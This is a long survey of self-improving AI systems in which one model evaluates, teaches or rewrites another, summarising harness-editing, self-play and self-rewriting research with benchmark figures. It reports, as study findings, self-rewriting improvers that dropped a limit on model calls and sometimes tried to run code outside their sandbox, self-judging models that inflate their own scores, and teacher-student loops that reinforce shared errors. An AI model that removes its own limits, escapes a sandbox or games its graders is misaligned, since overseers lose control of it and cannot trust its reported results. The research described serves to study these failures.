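# Self-improving AI in which one system evaluates and extends another: designs and known difficulties

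## What the two systems are and what each one does

Self-improving AI is software that helps make itself or its successor better at some task. In many designs, a primary system does the task and a secondary system tests, teaches or rewrites the primary one. The design becomes recursive when the secondary system is also improved and the improved version goes back to work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this loop to I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's later "seed AI".

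*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of this kind. The primary system repairs bugs in open-source software. It receives a bug report and a copy of the program, works through the code by typing commands, and submits a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The secondary system is a stronger model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which reads the records of failed repairs and edits the software around the first model. Some of the failures had little to do with programming skill. For example, the agent could fix a bug by creating a new file but then submit an empty patch and score zero, because the version-control tool leaves new files out of a patch until someone registers them. The edited software detects the empty patch and tells the agent to register its files. Another edit warns the agent when it is about to run out of steps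 or time, which previously caused it to submit nothing.

### The parts of an agent

Such an agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting the weights so that its output comes to resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model has no examples to copy. It makes attempts, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the training rule adjusts the weights to make the steps in well-rewarded attempts more likely. Wei and colleagues give a reward of 1 if a patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not, and their rule compares several attempts at the same bug. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that bug.

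The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that turn it into an agent, which can do things the model can't do alone, such as open a file. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces many agent failures to the harness. For instance, an agent may report success without checking the result or repeat a step that has already failed.

Researchers measure improvement with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified holds 500 real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, and an agent's score is the percentage it resolves. A held-out test is stricter because the improving system never sees its tasks, and they play no part in choosing changes. *Self-Harness* meets only the first condition. It hides a group of tasks it calls "held-out" from the model that writes the edits, but uses the scores on those tasks to help decide which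 edits to keep. Given enough edits to choose from, some will do well on those tasks by luck, so the final score on that group may slightly overstate the system's performance.

### Four steps, and four things to change

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide a round of improvement into four steps, in short diagnose, propose, evaluate and install. *Self-Harness* follows nearly the same order. In one of its runs, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, resolved 19.5% of a 100-bug subset of SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately bare harness.

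The system diagnoses problems by running the agent on a set of tasks and grouping the failures. Two failures belong in the same group only if the tests rejected them for the same reason and the same agent behavior caused them. Timeouts, for example, can come from different habits that need different repairs. The model then proposes several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one group of failures and accompanied by a note on what it might break. The system evaluates each edit by rerunning the agent with it on both the diagnosis tasks and the hidden tasks. An edit passes only if the agent solves more tasks in at least one set and no fewer in the other. The system installs the edits that passed by merging them, and the next round starts from the merged version.

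The edits kept for Qwen added instructions to inspect the patch and run the relevant tests before submitting, along with a helper agent for these checks. On one bug in Django, a framework for building websites, the agent using the old harness submitted a patch without successfully running the relevant tests, and the patch failed. With the new harness, the agent ran a suite of 49 tests first, and its patch passed. Qwen's score on the 100 bugs rose to 41.5%.

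The same model, with the same weights, did the repairs and wrote the edits. "Primary" and "secondary" are therefore roles that one model or several can fill. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly treats the "self" in self-improvement as describing only the loop's structure.

A secondary system can change four things: the tasks, the grades, the code and the weights. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. They define an agent as a model plus a harness acting in an environment, and treat the source of feedback separately.

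Changing the tasks means choosing what the primary system practices on. In Wei and colleagues' loop, each new round of harness edits uses the bugs that the agent never solved during the previous round of training. Reusing the original bugs instead lowered the final score from 71.6% to 70.1%. Grades can come from people, test results or another model acting as judge, and whoever controls the grades decides what counts as improvement. Code here means the harness. The secondary system normally changes the weights indirectly, by supplying examples or rewards that a training rule uses to update them.

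The changes to the harness and the weights interact. In the version of the loop where the agent's own model writes the edits, Wei and colleagues measured a score of 61.0% at the start, 64.5% with the final harness and original weights, 64.4% with the final weights and original harness, and 69.5% with the final versions of both. The combined gain was 8.5 points, more than the 6.9 points from adding the separate gains.

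Designers usually forbid the editing system from changing some components. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets its editing agent write to the harness but only read the verifier and the model settings. Otherwise the agent could raise the score by disabling the verifier or swapping in a different model.

### Teaching, improving, and improving the improver

People use "self-improvement" for at least three arrangements, and Wei and colleagues ran all three on the same starting agent. The figures are percentages of bugs resolved. SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro cover programming languages and kinds of work outside the training tasks, which all came from Python projects.

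| Arrangement | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 61.0 | 54.2 | 58.3 |
| Fine-tuning on Opus 4.8's solutions | 65.0 | 49.6 | 49.1 |
| Opus 4.8 edits the harness, weights fixed | 69.1 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| Opus 4.8 edits the harness, weights trained in between | 71.6 | 61.4 | 66.0 |
| The agent's own model edits the harness, weights trained in between | 69.5 | 59.7 | 65.2 |

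Fine-tuning on Opus 4.8's solutions is ordinary teacher-student training, in which a fixed teacher model supplies worked answers and the student model learns to reproduce them. In this case, the student got better at the kind of bug it was trained on and worse at other kinds.

In the two arrangements where Opus 4.8 edits the harness, the agent being repaired changes from round to round while Opus 4.8 stays the same, so these are self-improvement with a fixed improver. Wei and colleagues made the harness edits with a method from *Meta-Harness* (2026), in which a coding agent reads the code, scores and activity logs of earlier versions before it writes a new one.

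*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts a system as recursive if a change it keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The last arrangement in the table meets this test at least in part, because the model trained in the first round writes the second round of edits. Its score of 69.5% is hard to distinguish from the 69.1% that Opus 4.8 reached by editing the harness alone, since repeated runs vary by a point or two. The fairer comparison is with the other arrangement that trains the weights, in which a fixed outside model writes the edits. That arrangement scored 2.1 points higher. In this experiment, having the trained model write the next edits removed the need for a stronger model but did not produce a better agent than the stronger model could.

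The loop did not change the number of candidate harnesses tried each round, which the researchers had set at six, or the rules for picking a winner and training the weights. Whether to call such a system recursive depends on how much of the improver has to change, so the term needs a more exact definition.

### The policy, the learning choices and the rule that revises them

Pu and colleagues define recursive self-improvement with three symbols. The policy, h, is whatever does the task: the model together with its prompts, memory and tools. The learning choices, B, govern how the policy learns, for example which data to train on and what to reward. (Their own term for B is "inductive bias".) The rule U revises B, and it can revise itself. With t counting the rounds, two equations describe one round:

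hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁ | Bₜ)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

In the first equation, A is the learning process. It takes the current policy and new experience E, such as records of attempted repairs, and returns a new policy. The bar means that A runs under the current learning choices, B. In the second equation, the current rule U takes the learning choices, the new policy and feedback F on how earlier attempts at improvement went, and returns new learning choices and a new version of itself. The definition is recursive only because U appears on both sides of this equation. The order of the equations matters because a change to B or U takes effect only in the next round. If a round yields no acceptable change to the policy, B or U, that one carries over unchanged.

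A component's use determines which symbol it belongs to. A prompt that tells the agent to run tests before submitting is part of h, while a prompt used to pick which corrected repairs to train on is part of B, even if both are in the same file. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review about robots, distinguishes the learner from the improver in the same way.

Pu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with three imagined variants of a coding agent, all based on the diagnosis that the agent keeps submitting untested patches.

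In the first, the agent revises its own working instructions so that they require tests before submission. The revision does well on coding tasks outside the ones that prompted it, and the system keeps it. Only h has changed. (A reminder that lasts for a single submission would not count, because nothing carries over.)

The second variant changes the prompt that selects training examples, not the working instructions, so that later training includes more corrected cases of missed tests. The current U counts failures and proposes one new selection rule. A trial training run shows whether the rule yields a better policy. If it does, the system keeps the rule, which changes B.

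The third variant changes how the system arrives at selection rules. U now searches over several candidate rules instead of counting failures and proposing one rule. To find out whether the new procedure is better, the system has to run trial rounds of improvement with it and examine the resulting policies under the same outside criteria and the same total budget. If the new procedure passes, it replaces the old one in U and governs later revisions of B. Only this variant is recursive in Pu and colleagues' sense.

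Checking a change takes more work at each step from h to B to U. A change to h requires a run through some tasks, a change to B also requires a training run, and a change to U requires several rounds of improvement. That may be part of why so many systems described as self-improving don't change U. Promptbreeder, an earlier system that Pu and colleagues classify, evolves both its task prompts and the prompts that rewrite them, so h and B both change, but the procedure that rewrites the rewriting prompts stays fixed. The loop that Wei and colleagues call recursive also seems to stop at B by this definition, since training changes the model that proposes the edits but not the schedule around it.

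### The regress of improvers

A fixed improver can improve a system only up to a limit. Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code, optimizing its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero. The compiler now runs faster, but it has only the optimizations it started with.

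The obvious remedy is to train the improver too. *Harness-R1* (2026) does this with a separate model of 9 billion weights that edits the harness of a frozen agent. The editor learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward depends on how well the agent does when it reruns the same batch of tasks with the edit in place. Average success on three benchmarks rose from 44.3% to 53.6%. But the rule that trains the editor is still fixed, and it doesn't directly favor edits that would help only on other tasks, because the rerun gives them no reward. Another system could revise that rule, but it would have limits of its own. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an infinite regress, in which each added system only moves the problem up a level.

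The proposed solution is self-reference, in which the improver is part of what it can edit, so no further level is needed above it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried this in a small neural network. In an ordinary network, a learning algorithm written by people changes the weights, and the network has no access to them. Their network can change all of its own weights, including those that determine the changes. A layer of N units has about N² weights, so the network must produce many changes from few outputs. It does this by multiplying each number in one short list of outputs by each number in another, which gives a grid of weight changes.

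Kirsch and Schmidhuber started from random weights and let the network modify itself, giving more running time to the versions that scored better. On a choice between two levers, one of which always gives a reward, the network found the right lever after about 40 modifications, but plain random changes to the weights did just as well. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than random changes did. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection had favored networks that were good at changing themselves as well as at the task. Both problems are very small, so the result is suggestive at most.

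The rule that better versions get more running time is still outside the loop, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether it is itself a minimal optimizer of the kind they set out to remove. *Hyperagents* puts the improver and the agent it improves into one editable program, but its main experiments kept the language model, the evaluation and the rule for choosing which version to build on fixed. Self-reference has so far made the fixed part smaller without eliminating it. Pu and colleagues warn that if the improver can also revise the evaluation criteria, a higher score may mean only that the system now measures something else, which is a reason to keep the evaluation fixed.

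## Teachers that set tasks, grade answers and write training data

Some secondary systems change the primary one only through training, by supplying tasks, grades or written answers. Papers mostly call the pair teacher and student, or proposer and solver. The two systems often start as copies of one model, and sometimes a single model does both jobs.

### Tasks at the edge of the student's ability

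Reinforcement learning on math and code needs many problems with known answers, and people have usually had to collect them. In 2011, Schmidhuber's PowerPlay already searched for its own next problem. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model invents small programming puzzles and then solves them, and a Python interpreter runs the programs.

Suppose the model, acting as teacher, writes a program that doubles a number and adds one, and picks 4 as the input. Python runs the program and returns 9. In one kind of puzzle, the student sees the program and the input and must give the output. In another, the student sees the program and the output and must give an input, and any input that produces 9 is correct. In the third kind, which is the hardest to fake, the student sees some pairs of inputs and outputs and must write a program that also works on pairs it has not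 seen.

Python checks every answer. The student's reward is 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The teacher's reward depends on the student's success rate, r, over several attempts. It is 0 if the student always or never solves the puzzle, and 1 − r otherwise, so a puzzle solved once in five tries gives the teacher 0.8. Both rewards are used in a single update of the shared weights, so the same model is trained to set puzzles and to solve them.

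When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open model for programming, only on code puzzles, its average score on six math benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Across math and coding together, the gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 13.2 points at 14 billion. An independent replication, *reproducing absolute zero*, found a gain of about 10 points on held-out puzzles. The teacher's reward in that run stayed low until about step 180 of 200, so it is less clear how much a well-trained teacher contributed.

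Python can't grade a word problem in geometry. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the student's own majority stand in for the answer key. Their teacher and student begin as copies of the same model and train in turns. In the teacher's turn, it writes a math question and the student, with its weights frozen, answers ten times. Let p be the fraction of those answers that agree with the most common one. The teacher's reward is

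1 − 2 |p − ½|

minus a penalty if the question's wording resembles others in the batch. If five of the ten answers agree, p is 0.5 and the question pays 1.0. If nine agree, p is 0.9, which is 0.4 away from one half, and the question pays 0.2. If all ten agree it pays nothing.

This formula favors questions from which the student can learn, since the student learns nothing from a question whose answers all earn the same reward. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 1. The teacher's reward peaks at the same point as the variance. As the student trains, its answers to a question may go from splitting five to five to splitting nine to one, which cuts the teacher's reward for that question by 80% and makes harder questions more rewarding. The questions did get harder in practice. A student frozen after the first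 round of training answered 59.0% of that round's questions correctly and 47.0% of the third round's.

In the student's turn, the teacher writes 8,000 questions and the student again answers each one ten times. The system keeps the questions whose most common answer appears three to seven times, and uses that answer as the label. The student then trains on these questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, another small open model, on seven math benchmarks from 42.6% to about 49%. With questions from an untrained teacher, it reached only 45.0%, so the teacher's training accounts for more than half of the gain here.

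*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Meta, applies the scheme to questions that require search and gives both models a search engine. The teacher reads documents and writes a question with its answer, which the student then has to find by searching. The teacher's reward is (n − k)/(n − 1) if k of the student's n attempts match the teacher's answer, but zero if all or none match. A student with 3 billion weights, trained without any human-written questions, averaged 32.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, a similar agent trained on human-made questions and answers. At 7 billion weights, the student averaged 37.2% and Search-R1 38.4%.

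This table assumes five attempts for all three rewards so that they are easier to compare, and it leaves out the penalties for format and repetition.

| Matching attempts out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero: matches Python's result | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| R-Zero: matches the student's most common answer | – | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dr. Zero: matches the teacher's written answer | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

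Absolute Zero and Dr. Zero give the teacher the highest reward for a task that the student can barely do. That makes sense with a reliable answer key, because a single success shows that the task is possible. R-Zero has no answer key, so if all five of the student's answers differ, the question may well be flawed. A reward that peaks when about half the answers agree is therefore safer.

### The same model with more time to think

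A teacher can be better than its student even when both use the same weights. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, a neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses this network to explore hundreds of continuations, and the moves it explores most are usually better than the network's first choice. The program plays against itself using these stronger moves. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the games' actual results, so the next search starts from a better network. Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification generalizes this by replacing the search with any slow procedure that gets better answers out of the current model. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those,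 and the person combines the results. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with that model. The scheme depends on combined answers being better than direct ones, and it has no test of this comparable to the rules of chess, which determine who won a game.

Wei and colleagues tried the more familiar form of distillation and found that copying Opus 4.8's bug fixes made the student worse at unfamiliar kinds of bug. Training data written by a model can also overwrite earlier abilities, which is a difficulty for SEAL, where a model writes its own fine-tuning data, and a cause of model collapse. Such data can also pass on traits that a reader would not notice in the text.

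### Grading answers that have no key

Essays and advice have no answer key, so training loops that use them need a judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had one model both write and judge the answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt and scores each out of 5 against a written checklist. Training then makes it more likely to write the highest-scoring answer and less likely to write the lowest-scoring one. The updated model writes and grades the next batch. On AlpacaEval 2, in which another model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate of Llama 2 70B rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over two rounds. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favor long answers, so part of the gain may reflect length.

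That method trains the model's writing and leaves its grading to improve as a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues also had the model compare its own judgments. When it has graded the same answer twice, it picks the better judgment, and these choices become training data for the judge. They also added a control on length. Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2. But over training, the model increasingly picked whichever judgment gave the higher score, which pushed the grades toward the maximum of 5. Once most answers get a 5, the grades do little to show which answer is better.

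*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) counts model judges and model-written training data among the standard building blocks of the strongest models, but still lists the reliability of self-generated judgments as an open problem. (Weston also worked on both of the 2024 papers.) Where answers can be checked, newer loops replace the judge with an interpreter or a vote. Elsewhere, some researchers try to train the judge on something other than its own scores.

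In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) take the second approach. They point out that a frozen judge limits the student, because further training doesn't help once the judge can't tell which of the student's answers are better. A judge that learns from its own scores risks reinforcing its own biases. They therefore train a teacher, a student and a judge, and build the judge's training pairs from answers whose ranking they can predict from how the answers were produced.

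One type of pair contains the student's and the teacher's answers to a task the teacher set. The student's answer counts as better because the student has trained to answer such tasks, while the teacher has trained only to make them difficult. The other type borrows Christiano's amplification. The teacher splits a task into parts, the student answers each part, and the teacher combines the answers. The combined answer counts as better than the student's direct answer to the whole task, so these pairs give the judge examples of answers slightly above the student's current level.

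The judge, J, gives each answer a score, and its loss on a pair is −log σ(J(better) − J(worse)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the judge scores the better answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the worse answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and the update changes the weights more.

The teacher's reward in this system is 1 minus the judge's average score for the student's answers, less a penalty for repetition. Unlike the rewards in the table, it doesn't drop to zero for an impossible task, on which every answer would score badly. A separate step keeps the practice near the student's level by selecting the training tasks on which the judge's scores for the student's answers vary most.

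J-Zero beat the better-performing alternatives by an average of 4.2 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on the others. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the competing loops got worse after two. The ranking within each pair is probably right but not guaranteed, since a combined answer can easily be worse than a direct one. The judge also started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model already trained to score answers, so the "zero data" in the paper's title applies to the loop but not to the judge's earlier training.

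### Votes that become less accurate

R-Zero's student can learn from a majority vote of its own answers because the vote is right more often than a single answer. Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each round, treating the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. On the first round's questions, the untrained student was right 48.0% of the time with a single answer, while the labels from the vote were right 79.0% of the time. The labels' accuracy fell to 69.0% in the second round and 63.0% in the third. The student that voted in the third round was right 45.0% of the time with a single answer, so the vote's lead had shrunk from 31 points to 18.

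In *AERO* (2026), a similar loop, the accuracy of majority-vote labels had fallen to 35.06% by the last of five rounds. The paper attributes the decline to the teacher setting harder problems. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) gives some support to that explanation. Its student starts with some human-labeled questions, then labels an existing pool, and its labels become more accurate from round to round. But an earlier method, SRT, also used existing questions and trained on majority votes, and *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that it improved at first, then collapsed in longer runs. Filtering out questions on which the answers disagreed too much delayed the collapse.

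R-Zero's students got worse too. The 4-billion-weight model peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and dropped to 46.5% in the fourth, while a version with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round. Harder questions don't fully explain the decline, since a student can learn from them if the labels are good enough. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, check the validity of 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, where the rest had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or similar faults.

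The filter made matters worse. Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove ambiguous questions, on the grounds that the student's answers to them would scatter. But an ambiguous question can also split the student roughly in half, and that is the pattern the filter looks for. Among the fifth-round questions that passed it, only 27.6% were valid. (The teacher's reward has the same weakness, since it too pays for disagreement whatever the cause.)

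To see how much the invalid questions mattered, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions included the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them in the second. Training on the original set barely raised the model's average on seven math benchmarks, from 46.2% to 46.5%, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9%.

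The questions were also repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so a teacher can avoid most of it by changing the notation or the numbers. The largest type was spread across 22 of the penalty's clusters, so it looked like 22 small, unrelated groups of questions.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first trains the student to answer "invalid" when a question is faulty. If more than half of the student's responses to a new question are "invalid", the teacher loses reward. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the batch, and a single match in type cancels the question's reward. A question has about a 43% chance of passing this check if 10% of the batch is of the same type, and about a 6% chance if 30% is. If a fraction s of the student's answers agree,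 a question that passes both checks earns the smaller of s and 1 − s, which is half of R-Zero's reward.

After ten rounds, R-Quest's student scored 5.75 points above the original model on the math benchmarks, while R-Zero's scored 11.57 points below it. R-Quest does not call a stronger model once its loop is running, but it still relies on outside knowledge that R-Zero did not have. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the examples that taught R-Quest's student to recognize faulty questions, and some of those examples are reused in training every round.

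### Teachers and students that agree on wrong answers

Dr. Zero takes its answers from documents rather than votes, but the answers can still be wrong because the teacher can misread a document. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce wrong answers without eliminating them. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens to those errors over three rounds.

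Chen and colleagues use the term "co-cheating" for cases where a teacher and student both come to earn rewards from the teacher's mistake. The term doesn't imply any intent to coordinate. For example, a document might give 1923 as the year a bridge opened, but the teacher writes down 1932. At first the student answers 1923 and gets no credit. Training on the teacher's answer makes 1932 more likely. In the next round the teacher writes another question from the same document and repeats the mistake. The student now sometimes answers 1932 too, and the teacher is rewarded for what looks like a well-chosen, difficult question.

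Researchers ran Dr. Zero with two sizes of Qwen3.5 and saved each source document, the teacher's answer and the student's five attempts. After training, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, worked out the right answers from the documents. In the first round, teacher and student agreed on a wrong answer in 0.4% of cases for the smaller model and 0.3% for the larger. By the third round, the figures were 6.1% and 8.8%. Agreement between teacher and student, which is the loop's measure of progress, had risen without a matching rise in correct answers.

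Checking the answers more carefully before training did little. One version had the same model answer every question six more times, three with the document and three without, and dropped the question unless the two sets of answers agreed. False agreement fell only to 5.7% and 7.2%. Using a separate model to score the teacher's questions also didn't help if that model had trained on questions from the same documents, because it had learned the same errors.

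Their better remedy, CrossFit, divides the documents into two groups and trains an extra student on each. Each extra student answers questions about the group it didn't train on, so it can't have learned the teacher's mistakes about those documents. The main student still trains on everything. False agreement fell to 3.0% and 3.7%. On seven search benchmarks, the main student averaged 48.8% for the smaller model and 51.2% for the larger, compared with 40.0% and 42.8% under the original loop. Some shared errors remain, because both extra students come from the same original model and the documents can overlap in content.

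Pu and colleagues cite this work as a case where the scores used to accept training data rise while the system reinforces its errors. CrossFit's results suggest that the source of an evaluator's training data matters more than whether the evaluator is a separate model.

### Checks from outside the loop

In Absolute Zero, Python computes the output of each program the teacher writes, so the teacher can't record a wrong output, even if the student agrees with it. The teacher can still write pointless programs. This design also limits the range of tasks. The system accepts only programs that return the same result every time, which it tests by running each one twice, and it rejects programs that use certain risky packages. Skills outside code can improve only by transfer from these tasks.

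Training on exact answers does not always give better results than training on noisier ones. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B-Base. Absolute Zero, which uses exact answers, reached 46.4% on the math benchmarks, while R-Zero reached 49.9%. R-Zero practices on math directly, and within a few rounds this outweighed its noisier labels. The comparison ends before R-Zero begins to decline, so it gives little evidence about which would be ahead after ten rounds.

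Many systems fall between these two. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the teacher a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the student's practice. Huang and colleagues also tried adding human labels. Running R-Zero before training on a set of human-labeled math problems raised the score by 2.35 points over training on those problems alone. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start also helped, but less. They suspect that the self-made labels diluted the better ones.

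## Agents that rewrite another agent's code

A secondary system can also rewrite the harness around a language model without changing the model's weights. A harness is ordinary software, so an agent that can repair other people's programs can also work on an agent's code, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. These edits need no training run, and a person can read them line by line. The designs differ mainly in how much the editor may change, especially whether it may change itself.

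### A program that improves programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, made one short program editable. They call it an improver. It takes a piece of code, s, a utility function, u, which scores code, and a language model, L. The seed improver, which they wrote by hand, asks the model for several better versions of s, scores each one with u and returns the best:

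s′ = I(u, s, L)

The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself, as long as there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by what it achieves. Its meta-utility, û, is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set D of practice tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

In each round, the current improver receives its own source code as the thing to improve and û as the measure of success. What it returns is the next improver:

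Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

An improver that proposes new versions of itself has to try each one on every practice task, so the number of model calls grows quickly. With four versions and five tasks, choosing among the versions takes twenty improvement attempts, each with its own calls to the model.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain positions hold an odd or an even number of ones. A few of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, average accuracy on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. For example, GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed replacing random pieces of text in the code, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the longer improver.

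GPT-4's better improvers used standard search methods, such as keeping the few best candidates and working on all of them. These methods also helped with other problems. One improver was developed over four rounds on the bit puzzle and then used unchanged on 3-SAT, where a program has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It reached 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the seed improver. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, it gained only 1.5 points.

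An agent that can edit a program can also edit any limits written inside it. Zelikman and colleagues first put the limit on model calls in the seed improver's prompt. Later versions dropped the instruction, and the loop selected them because versions that exceeded the limit scored better. In a separate test, GPT-4 rewrote the seed improver 10,000 times, and 0.42% of the results tried to run code outside the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. Adding a warning to the code made no significant difference. The scoring code also had a flaw that gave predictions in an unexpected array shape an "accuracy" of over 1,000%.

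Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. They also point out that the loop selects improvers only for how well they do on puzzles, and that an improver that does better on puzzles isn't necessarily better at improving itself.

### The best agent so far edits the next one

In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a method from 2024, a meta agent writes new agents. It can edit only one function of each, and it never edits itself. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, dropped the separate meta agent. Their system, SICA, keeps every version of a coding agent in an archive with its results. In each round, the best version so far reads the archive, picks an improvement and writes it into the agent's code. The system then tests the new version and archives it, whether or not it is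 better.

"Best" means highest utility, which depends on correctness, cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Costs above $10 count as $10, and an agent that hits the 300-second limit gets half of its score U. A version that fails quickly and cheaply can therefore score not far below one that succeeds slowly and at high cost. For example, a wrong answer that costs $1 and takes 60 seconds earns 0.425, while a correct answer that costs $9 and takes 270 seconds earns 0.55.

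Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds for about $7,000, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, whose problems resemble those in competitive programming. They also built a test of editing files and a test of finding where the code defines a name. These are some of the versions' scores, in percent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Editing files | Finding definitions |
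|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 17 | 65 | 82 | 35 |
| 4 | 38 | 54 | 88 | 31 |
| 9 | 47 | 61 | 88 | 40 |
| 12 | 44 | 64 | 91 | 38 |
| 13 | 27 | 61 | 86 | 40 |
| 14 | 53 | 67 | 94 | 34 |
| 15 | 51 | 71 | 91 | 40 |

The SWE-bench score rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, but not steadily. Version 4 more than doubled the starting score on SWE-bench but lost 11 points on LiveCodeBench. Version 13 scored 17 points below version 12 on SWE-bench. The selection rule limits the damage from a bad version because the next edit starts from the best version rather than the latest.

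The 53% is the highest of sixteen scores on the same 50 tasks that guided the search. With only 50 tasks, its standard error as an estimate for the whole benchmark is about 7 percentage points. The starting score probably also underestimated the model's ability, because a slow agent runs out of time on tasks that its model could solve. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to edits that saved time and money. For example, the first version could only overwrite whole files, while later versions had tools for changing a few lines.

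The edits helped little on problems the model could already solve by itself. On a mix of competition math and graduate-level science questions, the agent started at an average of 76% and barely improved. OpenAI's o3-mini, which the agent used for reasoning, scored 87% on the math and 79% on the science without any harness. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning. They also found that early ideas shaped later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea tended to produce variations on it.

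### An archive that keeps weaker versions in play

If every edit starts from the best agent, the search can't pass through a version that is worse at first but leads to a better one. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let new edits start from any archived agent. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores instead of proof.

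In each round, the system chooses a parent agent. A model then receives a fixed prompt containing the parent's code, the log of one attempt at a task and the hidden tests for that task. The model proposes one general improvement, written as a bug report, and the parent makes the change to its own code. The system tests the resulting child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if the child can still edit code. It tests the most promising agents on a further 140. A child enters the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

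The choice of parent favors agents with high scores and few offspring. *Hyperagents*, the successor to this system, uses a similar rule, which gives each agent the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

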